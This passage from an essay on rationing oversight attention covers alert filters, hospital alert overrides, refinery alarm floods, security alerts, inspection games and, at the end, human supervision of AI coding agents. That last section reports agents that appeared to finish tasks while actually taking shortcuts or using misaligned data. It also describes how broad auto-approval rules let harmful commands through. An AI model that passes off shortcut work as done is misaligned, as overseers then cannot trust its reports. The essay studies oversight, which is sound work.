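The theory gives only rough guidance on summaries. Bloedel and Segal ask whether to give a boss all the details or just an executive summary, and they conclude that it is best to give a recommendation in clear cases and details in close ones. Giving only a recommendation every time would not work, because the boss would sometimes ignore it. Chen and colleagues extend their model to people who must make an effort to interpret advice, and find that making the advice easier to interpret can worsen the final decision, because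 people who understand it may stop their own inquiries too soon.

### Sampling what the alarm leaves out

Employers can also have someone examine a random sample of unflagged cases. No theorem in these models supports this, because the overseer in the models already knows the chance of failure among unflagged processes, while real overseers need to sample to estimate it. Chen and colleagues come closest when they recommend that audits record both what people finally decide and how much follow-up testing and checking they do after getting advice.

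Randomly sampling unflagged processes is useful for testing the alarm, but it is a very inefficient way to catch failures. With the original alarm, someone would have to check about 19,000 unflagged processes to find one failure. Suppose the employer wants to be 95 percent confident that unflagged processes fail less often than p*. That takes about 8,600 checks without a single failure, which would cost $860 at 10 cents each. If the alarm caught only half of all failures, the same number of checks would find four or five on average, and would find none only about 1 percent of the time. If the alarm is as good as its makers believe, there is still a one in three chance that the employer will find at least one failure and have to check more.

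The overseer has no reason to check unflagged processes unprompted, because each one is below the threshold at which checking is worth the effort. The employer therefore has to assign this work. The sample also has to be random, since people who pick their own cases will pick the ones that already look odd.

The employer can find more failures by sampling most heavily just below the alarm's threshold. If the readings are normally distributed, as assumed above, about 86 percent of the failures the alarm misses fall in the next-highest band of readings, which contains only 15 percent of the working processes. About 1 process in 3,500 in that band is failing, so each check is more than five times as likely to find something. But this finds only failures that the alarm nearly caught. A fault that leaves the reading unchanged could be anywhere, so some of the sample has to come from processes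 that look perfectly healthy. Sentinels can't replace this part of the sample, because an employer can plant only errors that somebody has already thought of. (Unpredictable checks may also deter people from hiding failures, which is a separate reason for them.)

### Who writes the filter?

A filter shifts the decision about what to ignore from the overseer to whoever writes the filter, and that person also has limited attention. They have to know what can go wrong, how much each failure would matter and how much effort the overseer is willing to make.

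The last of these is harder than it looks. The best filter for the tanks at λ = 0.6 leaves the overseer only just willing to read all three messages. If the overseer is tired and λ is actually 0.7, they again learn little more than a direction, and from worse information, so the average loss is 0.28. Showing them everything would have kept it to 0.22. A cautious designer could report about 1 in 7 low and high tanks as normal instead of 1 in 15. That filter would work at either value of λ, but it would double the loss at 0.6 from 0.045 to 0.09.

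The writer may also have other aims. Bloedel and Segal find that a sender who disagrees with the receiver about the right action may distract the receiver with detailed information about only the cases where the two disagree. Bloedel's example is an online retailer that wants revenue and gains when shoppers make mistakes. A contractor who runs a plant and also designs the client's dashboard is in a similar position, and could bury an awkward reading among 40 other accurate ones without withholding anything.

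A good reply to part of this objection is that the filter's author can make the decision once, with time to think and colleagues to review it, while the overseer would have to make it hundreds of times a shift. Taylor's assistant, who read every report so that the manager didn't have to, was useful for much the same reason. But the reply works only for failures the author has considered. For others, a filter can be worse than a cluttered screen, because an overseer who sees the raw readings might notice something strange by accident.

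## What have hospitals, control rooms and security teams learned about alerts?

Prescribing software is useful for studying how people respond to alerts because it records each warning and what the clinician did next. For example, when a doctor orders a drug that could interact badly with another, the software shows a warning, and the doctor either changes the order or overrides the warning.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Clinicians overrode 46 to 96 percent of them, depending on the study. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors later judged whether each override in a sample was appropriate. An override could be appropriate if, for instance, the patient had already taken the same drugs together without harm.

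| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% |
| Drug interaction | 0–95% |
| Older patients | 14–57% |

The ranges are wide partly because hospitals use different alerts and reviewers apply different criteria. Even the most favorable row may not hold at other hospitals. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95 percent of 4.4 million alerts, and that allergy alerts were among those they most often overrode inappropriately.

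The override rate is also a poor guide to how many overrides are mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in American primary care, after designers had screened out the unimportant ones. Clinicians overrode 60 percent of the alerts, and reviewers considered 68 percent of a sample of those overrides appropriate. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Clinicians overrode 78 percent of these, and reviewers considered only 29 percent of the sampled overrides appropriate. If the samples were typical, clinicians wrongly overrode about 19 of every 100 interaction alerts and 55 of every 100 kidney alerts.

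A doctor who overrides a warning may still act on it. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* gives the examples of stopping one of the interacting drugs or ordering a heart tracing. The software still records an override in these cases.

### What a rational clinician would override

*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that 5.8 percent of 1,799 alerts in a hospital were both correct and relevant to the patient. Suppose that this share of alerts deserves action, that changing an order loses $10 whether or not the change was needed, and that letting a dangerous order through loses $100 (the dollar figures are invented). The formulas for the one-process problem then give the best response for a clinician who finds attention fairly easy and for one who finds it twice as hard.

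| Price of attention per nat | Alerts overridden | Overrides that were right | Dangerous orders let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 86% | 99.6% | 7% |
| $40 | 85% | 97.5% | 37% |

Both clinicians override most alerts because most alerts are irrelevant. But the second checks less carefully and lets through more than five times as many dangerous orders. The second also changes more orders that were fine, so the override rate doesn't reveal the difference. A hospital could track its override rate for years without noticing that its doctors had become exhausted. To find out, it would need to measure what share of the alerts that mattered were overridden, which requires reviewing accepted alerts as well as overridden ones.

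One review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, blurs this distinction by treating high override rates as the behavioral side of alert fatigue. A clinician who received mostly useless alerts and correctly rejected only those would count as fatigued. The same confusion could arise over a developer who grants most approval requests from an AI agent.

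The theory limits the share of a rational clinician's overrides that can be mistaken. In the model, the clinician overrides an alert only if the remaining chance that it deserves action is below c/L, here 10 percent. Reviewers thought 71 percent of the kidney-alert overrides were inappropriate. If they were right, a rational clinician would have to consider changing the order at least 71 percent as bad as ignoring a valid alert. That is possible, since most patients who take a drug against the guidelines come to no harm, and changing a long-standing prescription takes time and may upset the patient. The other explanation is that the doctors were making mistakes. Either way, these overrides are much harder to defend as efficient than the roughly 84 percent of intensive care overrides that *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* describes as apparently appropriate.

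### Does the response wear off?

Whether it is rational to dismiss an alert depends on how accurate the alerts are, what is at stake and how busy the person is now. Fatigue means growing numb to a warning because of the number of alerts already seen. If people respond less to alerts while accuracy and workload stay the same, that would be evidence of fatigue.

The same decline could have two other causes. New users may start by trusting an alert and respond less as they learn how often it is wrong, so the test works best on people who already know its accuracy. A repeated alert may also be as correct as before but give the doctor no new information. A doctor who has already decided to keep a patient on a drug learns almost nothing from the fifth warning about it.

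Ancker, Edwards and colleagues came close to running this test in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at health centers in and around New York City. The clinicians received 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

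Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 16 percent of them, while the rest accepted 27 percent. After adjustment for other differences, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 percent lower chance of accepting any given reminder. More than a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had seen for the same patient in the same year, and each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats was associated with a 10 percent lower chance of acceptance.

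The results for repetition fit the theory, because repeats carry little information, and the results for the number of reminders fit a fixed attention capacity. But clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which a fixed capacity does not predict. Ancker and colleagues also found no effect of workload, but they measured it by patients and visits per year. A clinician with half as many visits may work half as many days, so this is a poor measure of how rushed each visit was.

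To test for fatigue itself, the study tracked how 46 clinicians responded to six newly introduced reminders. The clinicians did not become less responsive over time. Acceptance of drug warnings could not have declined much, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of them to begin with.

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) did find a decline. For 36 weeks, 178 doctors received an alert when a patient might qualify for a particular clinical trial. Their response rate fell by 2.7 percent per time period but was still between 30 and 40 percent at the end. This looks more like fatigue, since the alert concerned the same trial throughout. But the doctors may also have learned how few of their patients would join, or already approached the patients most likely to. Unlike the reminders in New York, which concerned the patient's own care, the alert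 mainly helped researchers.

Doctors in the kidney study who triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5 percent of them, compared with an average of 70 percent among those who triggered 20 or fewer. Fatigue seems an unlikely cause, because the software's medication alerts of all kinds averaged only 115 per prescriber over three years, or about three a month. More likely, overriding alerts leads to more of them. A doctor who keeps a patient on the drug may see the warning again at the next prescription, while one who switches drugs won't.

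One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said their hospital's alerts caused no fatigue because the alerts were ineffective and staff did not rely on them. Rational inattention theory predicts this for alerts far below the inattention threshold.

A better experiment would randomly assign experienced staff to see different numbers of alerts, then give them all the same test alerts under the same workload. Repeating the test after a few days' rest would help separate tiredness from learning, as it would for Mackworth's long watches.

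### What happened when hospitals cut alerts

If a hospital removed three-quarters of the irrelevant alerts in the example above and none of the relevant ones, about one in five of the remaining alerts would deserve action. At $20 per nat, the clinician would then override about half of them instead of 86 percent, and would let through 1 percent of dangerous orders instead of 7 percent. The theory therefore predicts that people heed more of the true alerts when there are fewer false ones.

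*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports on a hospital that removed two kinds of non-critical alert, which together had appeared about 13,000 times a month. In a survey, 81 percent of doctors had said that the number of alerts overwhelmed them, and 55 percent had admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them. Prescribing did not change significantly after the removal. This suggests that the hospital lost little by removing those alerts, as one would expect if doctors were already ignoring them, but it does not show whether doctors paid more attention to the alerts that remained.

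A Dutch trial provides stronger evidence. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the design, in which nine intensive care units switched in random order to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* gives the results for 9,887 patients. Patients received 12 to 14 percent fewer high-risk combinations, staff monitored more of them properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care. The theory predicts this result, but four of the nine units had not used interaction alerts before, so some of the benefit probably came from adding useful alerts and not from removing useless ones.

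Hospitals can also keep all their alerts but grade them by severity. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues, who found that clinicians accepted 100 percent of the most severe drug interaction warnings where the software graded them and 34 percent where it did not. The 100 percent figure may not reflect doctors' attention, because some software makes the top grade a hard stop, which doesn't let the doctor continue with both drugs.

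Patient monitors raise the same problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. Some staff deliberately turned alarms off. In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, nurses in one intensive care unit answered a survey before and after the unit introduced software for adjusting alarm limits. The share who said they had seen a patient need urgent attention while nobody responded to the alarm fell from 44 to 25 percent. This is the right outcome to measure because it concerns true alarms, but the figures rely on nurses' recollections in a single unit. The median time nurses reported spending on unnecessary alarms stayed at 20 minutes per patient per shift.

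At the hospital that counted relevant alerts, pharmacists made 244 interventions when they reviewed patients' medication in full, and 158 of these were unrelated to any alert. Better alerts would have saved the pharmacists time but would not have replaced the review.

### Eleven minutes at Milford Haven

Alerts in hospitals usually arrive a few at a time, but a single fault in a control room can set off hundreds. On the morning of July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff kept running the cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Liquid was flowing into one of the unit's vessels but could not get out because an outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open.

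The excess liquid reached the flare system, which normally burns off waste gas, and overfilled a drum there. About five hours after the storm, an outlet pipe broke and released some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded. Nobody died, but 26 people suffered minor injuries.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found in its 1997 investigation report that the two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. The system labelled 87 percent of its alarms high priority, so the label did little to help the operators choose among them.

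Many alarms in such a flood have a common cause. Once an operator knows that the unit is upset, most of the later alarms add very little information, but the operator still has to read and acknowledge each one, so mutual information understates the effort. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* notes that the control panel graphics did not give operators the process overview they needed. A display comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it could have revealed the problem in one reading, even though the valve indicator was wrong.

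The alarms were one of several causes of the explosion. HSE also lists poor maintenance of instruments, a change to the plant that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had a better chance of discovering these problems in time, but the valve would still have needed repair.

### Limits on the alarm rate

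In 1999, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009 and the international standard IEC 62682 in 2014. Under ISA-18.2, a message should be an alarm only if it indicates a problem that requires a timely response from the operator. This rule follows the same logic as rational inattention, in which a person with two possible actions needs only two signals.

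| | Target per operator | Considered excessive |
|---|---|---|
| Steady operation (EEMUA 191) | 1 alarm in 10 minutes | more than 1 a minute |
| First 10 minutes of a major upset (EEMUA 191) | fewer than 10 alarms | more than 100 |

The operators at Milford Haven received alarms at a rate of 250 per 10 minutes. The ISA-18.2 standard defines a flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, and recommends that an operator spend less than 1 percent of the time in one.

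The standards also recommend that about 80 percent of alarms have low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. At those proportions, about 14 of the 275 alarms would have had high priority, compared with about 240 at the refinery's own proportions.

A single limit on the alarm rate is easy to audit, but the theory gives reasons to treat it as a rough guide. The limit counts ten alarms with one cause the same as ten unrelated ones, and ignores the harm a missed alarm could do. An engineer could also meet it by removing useful alarms. Such targets measure what appears on the screen, not whether operators catch more faults, and major accidents are too rare for one plant to learn much from its own record. Companies could learn more by testing operators on simulated faults before and after reducing alarms.

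### Accurate alarms that nobody needs

Companies employ security analysts to review alerts about possible intrusions into their computer networks. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who did this work and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centers. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives" and that the team still had to look at them.

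Further questioning showed that the software had worked correctly in most of these cases. The analysts distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant has happened, from what one of them called benign triggers, where the software correctly detects something that is legitimate in that organisation. For example, a rule may flag every computer with an outdated version of Java, although the company knows about the old versions and has chosen to keep them.

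One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name apparently included the words "drop table", which are also a command for deleting part of a database. Each sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The team could not switch the rule off, because a real attack might use the same words.

The distinction determines which remedy will work. A more sensitive or more precise detector can reduce false alarms, but it will keep reporting old versions of Java as long as they are installed. Analysts need to know whether the condition calls for action, and that depends on facts about the business that the detector doesn't have and the analysts often don't have either. One team spent time investigating a surge of unusual network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

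In the most famous case of an ignored security alarm, attackers stole credit card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that newly installed software had detected the malware and that a team in Bangalore had passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. A single missed alarm doesn't show whether the Minneapolis team was careless or was following a policy that was reasonable on average, though the case is often taken as a failure of attention. To tell which, one would need to know how many similar alarms the team had received and how many had been real.

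For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues collected 115 million network alerts from one security center over four years, or about 79,000 a day. The center protects a supercomputing facility in Illinois that recorded 227 successful attacks between 2002 and 2022, about 11 a year. At these rates, there are roughly 2.5 million alerts for every successful attack. No analyst could sensibly examine such alerts one at a time, even if each took little effort, so software has to combine them first.

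Security analysts seem to judge alarms without knowing much about the reasons for their judgments. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security center real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm indicated a true problem in 83 percent of cases, but could rarely justify their answers correctly. This is consistent with analysts learning only enough to choose an action. It could also reflect a habit of calling alarms false, which would score well if most of the alarms shown were false.

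Attention may be hardest to spare when an alert matters most, as it was at Milford Haven. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe a submarine sailor who watches for cyberattacks alongside other duties. Some of the alerts never clear because they come from the way the system was installed. The crew is busiest near the surface in crowded waters, which is also when an intrusion would do the most damage. Conklin and colleagues propose hiding low-value alerts when the crew is busy and escalating alerts more readily when the submarine's outside connections are active, but they have not yet tested whether this helps.

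People who create alerts often have little reason to remove them. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that they felt pressure to report every suspicious alarm to the customer because they feared fines or looking incompetent. Each report then takes up the customer's attention. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found something similar in a hospital system, which considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and gave accurate information, regardless of whether clinicians accepted it or patients benefited. The staff in charge admitted that there were too many alerts and hesitated to add more, but changed or retired few of the old ones.

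## What changes when those being watched respond to where the overseer looks?

So far, we have assumed that checking a process does not change its failure probability p. That is true of a worn bearing, which fails as often on inspection days as on any other. But a contractor who saves money by skipping maintenance will skip less of it if the overseer is likely to check, so p falls as checks become more likely.

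In economists' models, those who respond to being watched are people and firms with aims of their own. The results apply to an automated process only if its behavior depends on being watched, which someone would have to establish by comparing its behavior with and without an observer. Both kinds of behavior can occur in one plant, since a pump doesn't respond to inspections but the company that services it may.

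### The inspection game

Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn introduced inspection games in the early 1960s, with Cold War arms control in mind. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) gives a simple example. Each cell lists the inspected party's payoff first and the inspector's second.

| | Inspector looks | Inspector doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Party breaks the rule | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
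| Party complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the inspector always looked, the inspected party would comply, and the inspector could save effort by not looking. But if the inspector stopped looking, the party would break the rule, and the inspector would do better to look again. Neither can settle on one action, so in equilibrium each chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

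Let x be the chance that the inspector looks. The party is indifferent between breaking the rule and complying when

−x + 2(1 − x) = 0, so x = 2/3

Let y be the chance that the party breaks the rule. The inspector is indifferent between looking and not looking when

y − (1 − y) = −2y, so y = 1/4

Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs. If the party's penalty doubles from 1 to 2, the inspector looks half the time instead of two-thirds, and the party still breaks the rule a quarter of the time. To reduce violations, the employer has to change the inspector's payoffs. A look costs the inspector 1, and catching a violation is worth 4 more than missing it, before subtracting that cost. Halving the cost of a look would halve the violation rate from a quarter to an eighth.

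That ratio, the cost of a look divided by the benefit of a catch, is the inattention threshold for looks with a fixed cost. When p was fixed, it could be well below or well above the threshold, but a party that responds to inspection moves p to the threshold.

Something similar happens when the overseer can take partial looks. Suppose the failures in the one-process example, where attention costs $20 per nat, are now violations. Suppose also that the violator is deterred only by at least a two-thirds chance of getting caught, and that an honest party loses nothing when the overseer stops it by mistake. Violations then settle at about 1 in 970, the rate at which the overseer finds it worthwhile to catch two-thirds of them. If the price of attention doubles, the overseer still catches two-thirds, but violations rise to about 1 in 170, an increase that an employer who tracked only the share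 caught would miss.

### Why a timetable fails

A fixed inspection timetable fails for the same reason as always looking or never looking. The inspected party complies on the days it expects an inspection and breaks the rule on the others, so the inspector would do better to come on a different day.

Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, works out what to do instead with a limited number of inspections. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use in a five-day week, and the party can see when it has happened. The party plans one violation, and the penalty for being caught equals the gain from violating. The inspector should inspect with probability 1/6 on each of the first four days and 1/3 on the last. The last day needs more weight because a party that reaches it without an inspection knows that one is coming and can comply, giving up the gain but avoiding the penalty.

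An inspection every Wednesday leaves the party with the full gain from a violation. This random schedule also uses a single inspection, but it reduces the expected gain to two-thirds of that.

The inspector can do better still by announcing the odds of an inspection and sticking to them. This works only if the inspector would rather see compliance than catch a violation, which isn't true in Kolokoltsov and Yang's example. An inspector there who looks two-thirds of the time averages 0 if the party breaks the rule and -2/3 if it complies, so the inspector is better off when the party breaks the rule.

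Suppose instead that a caught violation leaves the inspector with −1 and a missed one with −4. The equilibrium rates don't change, and the inspector loses 1 on average. If the inspector publicly commits to looking two-thirds of the time, or slightly more to break the tie, the party does best to comply every time, and the inspector loses only about 2/3. Von Stengel proves the same for the longer game, where the inspector keeps the earlier random schedule but the party complies as long as any inspections remain.

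The inspector's promise is hard to keep because once everyone complies, every inspection finds nothing, and an inspector who decides case by case will stop looking. Von Stengel therefore has the inspector follow a randomising device, such as a roulette wheel, whose odds the other side can verify. An employer could likewise draw cases at random and assign them to the overseer. Sentinel tasks, which contain planted errors, apply the same logic to the overseer.

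### What surprise is worth in practice

Inspections of American nursing homes are unannounced, but their timing is predictable. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, by Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, finds that homes reduce their effort after an inspection, when another is unlikely, and increase it as the next one approaches. Patient survival follows the same pattern.

The best experimental evidence comes from Chile, which bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, each September. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, worked with the national fisheries service to randomly vary how often and how predictably officials visited street markets. The researchers then sent undercover shoppers to try to buy hake, so the results didn't depend on what officials saw. Unpredictable visits greatly reduced illegal sales, but predictable ones had little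 effect.

More frequent visits backfired, which the inspection game doesn't predict. In the game, an inspector who looks always detects any violation, so looking more often can only deter more. In the markets, vendors also learned from each visit how the officials worked, and they adapted faster. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), a later version of the paper, reports that the timing of these adaptations fits a model of learning. An overseer who adds checks of the same kind may therefore gain less than the arithmetic implies. A campaign asking consumers not to buy hake achieved about two-thirds as much as the unpredictable visits and was simpler for the government to run.

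*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, by Ball and Knoepfle, studies an agent whose work can produce a breakthrough or prevent a breakdown. Random inspections are best when the work mainly prevents breakdowns, and predictable ones are best when it mainly produces breakthroughs. Most overseers are there to prevent breakdowns, so the result favors random inspections for them, though it might not for someone supervising a research project.

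Surprise inspections use up attention on cases where nothing is wrong. An inspection regime finds fewer violations the more it deters, so a manager who judges inspections by the number of violations they uncover will cut the ones that work best. *Visible or Covert?* (2026) describes a related trade-off on public transport, in which uniformed ticket inspectors deter more fare evasion, while inspectors in plain clothes may catch more of the evaders but deter fewer.

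Mutual information is a poor measure of the overseer's effort, because it is zero for any check made when the overseer is already sure that everyone complies. Woodford's measure, which includes the effort of being ready to notice something, suits deterrence better.

### Conduct just inside the limit

Management by exception also fixes where the overseer looks. If the people who produce the results know the reporting limit and gain from deviating, they know how far they can deviate without being reported.

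Suppose the head of the earlier department, with its weekly costs of $10,000 and 10 percent limit, benefits from every dollar of overspending. Overspending of $900 a week, which could earlier happen by chance and go unnoticed, is now deliberate. Lowering the limit would only reduce how much the head could safely overspend, and keeping it secret would help only until people worked it out from which reports drew questions.

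The inspection game suggests leaving the limit in place and also checking some reports within it at random. If the department head gains g by overspending unnoticed and loses f when an investigator finds it, the checks deter overspending once their probability reaches

g / (g + f)

With a gain of $900 and a penalty of $9,000, the employer needs to check 1 report in 11. If the largest penalty it can impose is $900, it needs to check 1 in 2, so weaker penalties require more attention. The formula assumes that a check always reveals the overspending. If a check reveals it only half the time, the employer needs to check twice as often, which with the $900 penalty means checking every report.

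An employer who samples unflagged cases to test an alarm can stop once they have a good enough estimate of how well the alarm works, but checks meant to deter have to continue because their effect depends on people expecting more checks.

### Who is worth inspecting?

An overseer with a limited number of inspections also has to decide whom to inspect. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) studies a principal, such as a regulator or a client, who pays many agents and wants each to take a costly safety step. An agent who skips the step gets paid only if no inspection reveals it and no accident happens.

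Suppose the step costs the agent $10 and skipping it causes an accident 5 percent of the time. With the agent's other effort held constant, the agent takes the step if the pay is at least

10 / [1 − (1 − β) × 0.95]

where β is the chance of an inspection.

| Chance of inspection | Pay needed for safe work |
|---|---|
| none | $200 |
| 5% | $103 |
| 10% | $69 |
| 20% | $42 |

Pay can replace inspection because an agent with more to lose takes more care. But if skipping the step caused an accident only one time in 1,000, the pay needed without inspection would be $10,000. Fallah and Jordan prove that when accidents are rare enough, even paying the agent the full value of the work is not enough, so the principal has to inspect.

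They then consider a large group of agents who are identical except that half cost more to inspect. If pay alone could keep everyone safe, and the group is large enough relative to the number of inspections, the principal never inspects the costlier half. The next inspection would always do more good on an agent who is cheaper to inspect.

How large the group must be depends on the numbers. In the example above, suppose the principal has one inspection to allocate, and that inspecting an agent costs $50 for half the group and $500 for the rest. The costlier half gets some inspection in smaller groups, but none once there are nearly 600 agents.

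The uninspected agents in this model still take the safety step, because the principal pays them more to do so. If the principal stopped inspecting agents without raising their pay, they would do unsafe work. With 600 agents, the uninspected ones would get $200 each and the inspected ones about $188. Fallah and Jordan point out that agents therefore gain from being hard to inspect. The principal could respond by requiring in the contract that agents be easy to inspect, although the model doesn't include that option.

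### Attention that shapes who makes an effort

Where the overseer looks can also determine who finds it worthwhile to perform well. Echenique and Li (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination*, show this with an employer who must promote one of two equally able workers, Michael and Wendy. Each has an 80 percent chance of being productive after making an effort and a 60 percent chance otherwise. The employer gains 1 from promoting a productive worker and loses 0.3 for each nat of attention.

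Suppose the employer expects Michael to make the effort and Wendy not to. The best way to pay attention then favors Michael.

| | How often | Michael promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Michael is more productive | 32% | 98% |
| They are equal | 56% | 74% |
| Wendy is more productive | 12% | 9% |

To save attention, the employer barely distinguishes cases where Michael is ahead from cases where the two are level, and mainly watches for the rare case where Wendy is clearly better. Effort therefore raises Michael's chance of promotion by 9.8 percentage points but Wendy's by only 6.5. (Echenique and Li print 8.1 for Wendy, but their own formula gives 6.5.) If the effort is as unpleasant as losing 7 percent of the value of a promotion, Michael makes the effort and Wendy doesn't, as the employer expected.

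The same two people could equally well end up in a situation where the employer expects both to make the effort. The employer would then compare them evenly, effort would add 9.3 points to each one's chance, and both would make the effort.

The unequal outcome exists only when attention is moderately difficult for the employer. If attention required nothing of the employer, effort would add 7.3 points to Wendy's chance, and she would make the effort too. If attention were much more difficult, the employer would miss even Michael's effort too often for it to be worthwhile. Making attention slightly easier, for instance by giving managers more time for each evaluation, could therefore increase discrimination or reduce it. Under some conditions, the employer profits from the inequality, because comparing the workers evenly would motivate neither of them. Requiring equal chances of promotion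 removes the unequal outcome in this model without creating a new one.

The result depends on the workers competing for one reward. If each has a separate contract, inequality generally can't be the employer's most profitable outcome. The result also depends on the work of evaluating someone varying with what the employer already believes, as it does when that work is measured by mutual information. Echenique and Li find that inequality is harder to sustain as the most profitable outcome when they limit this dependence on beliefs, so the argument is weaker where evaluating someone takes the same work whatever the evaluator expects.

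*Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (Mu, Zheng and Trott, 2022) simulates a manager who sets wages for four workers over several rounds. The manager and the workers are programs that learn by trial and error. The manager sees hours and the team's total output automatically, but has to attend to each worker's output or effort to see it, and can't see ability. A worker can produce more per hour through greater ability or greater effort.

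The outcome depends heavily on what the manager neglects. When individual output is hard to observe, the manager pays workers more equally and somewhat more on average. The least able workers gain, the most able lose, and profit falls. When effort is hard to observe, workers try harder to look more able. Since they all do this, their relative output hardly changes, and the manager gets the extra work for almost the same wages.

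The manager would therefore benefit from a reputation for ignoring effort, but in any given set of rounds it gains by looking at effort, because that helps it judge ability. An inspector, by contrast, promises to look and is then tempted not to. Mu and colleagues had no data on human workers and warn against using the simulations for real decisions. Real employees might make less effort if it goes unnoticed.

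## How is human attention rationed over AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it edit files, run commands or send messages over many steps towards a goal someone has given it. The person using an agent usually oversees it too. They can approve each action in advance, watch the agent work and interrupt it, review the finished result, or audit a sample of results later.

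Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, report on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary lab tasks. The researchers there set a task, let the agent run, and then examine its output and logs, rather than watching it continuously. Closer review showed that some agents that appeared to have finished the job had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh also stress steering, or setting the agent's task, limits and permissions before it starts. They argue that a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. Fieldwork like this can show how oversight goes wrong, but it can't measure how often that happens.

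### What users approve

Most figures on how people supervise agents come from companies that sell agents. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. The February figures below come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study that The Greek Courier reprinted, and from The Decoder's news report on it, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The March figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the later ones from its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

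| Claude Code users | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| New users' sessions with full automatic approval | February 2026 | about 20% |
| Turns in which new users interrupt | February 2026 | 5% |
| Turns in which experienced users interrupt | February 2026 | about 9% |
| Permission requests approved | March 2026 | 93% |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks off | June 2026 | 25% |
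| Permission requests approved | August 2026 | 97% |
| Plans rejected | August 2026 | 39% |

With experience, users turn on automatic approval more often and interrupt the agent more often. They seem to move from approving every action to watching for trouble, which lets them choose when to look. But experienced users may also set harder tasks, which give them more reason to interrupt.

Like hospitals' override rates, the approval rate does not show how carefully people read, because most requests may deserve approval. Anthropic infers from the 97 percent that many users click through by reflex, which may be right, but the better evidence is that users reject 39 percent of plans. A plan determines many later actions and is in plain language, so reading it is worth more and takes less effort than reading a single command. (Some of these rejections may simply be requests for changes.)

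Many users also decide in advance what to ignore. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users of its coding agent, Codex, can likewise approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Such rules spare users from reviewing hundreds of harmless commands, but they also let the rare harmful command of the same type run without review.

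### Errors that start early

Another reason to look closely at plans is that errors can enter early and stay hidden for most of a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the median run, the error entered 18 percent of the way through and became visible after another 67 percent of the run.

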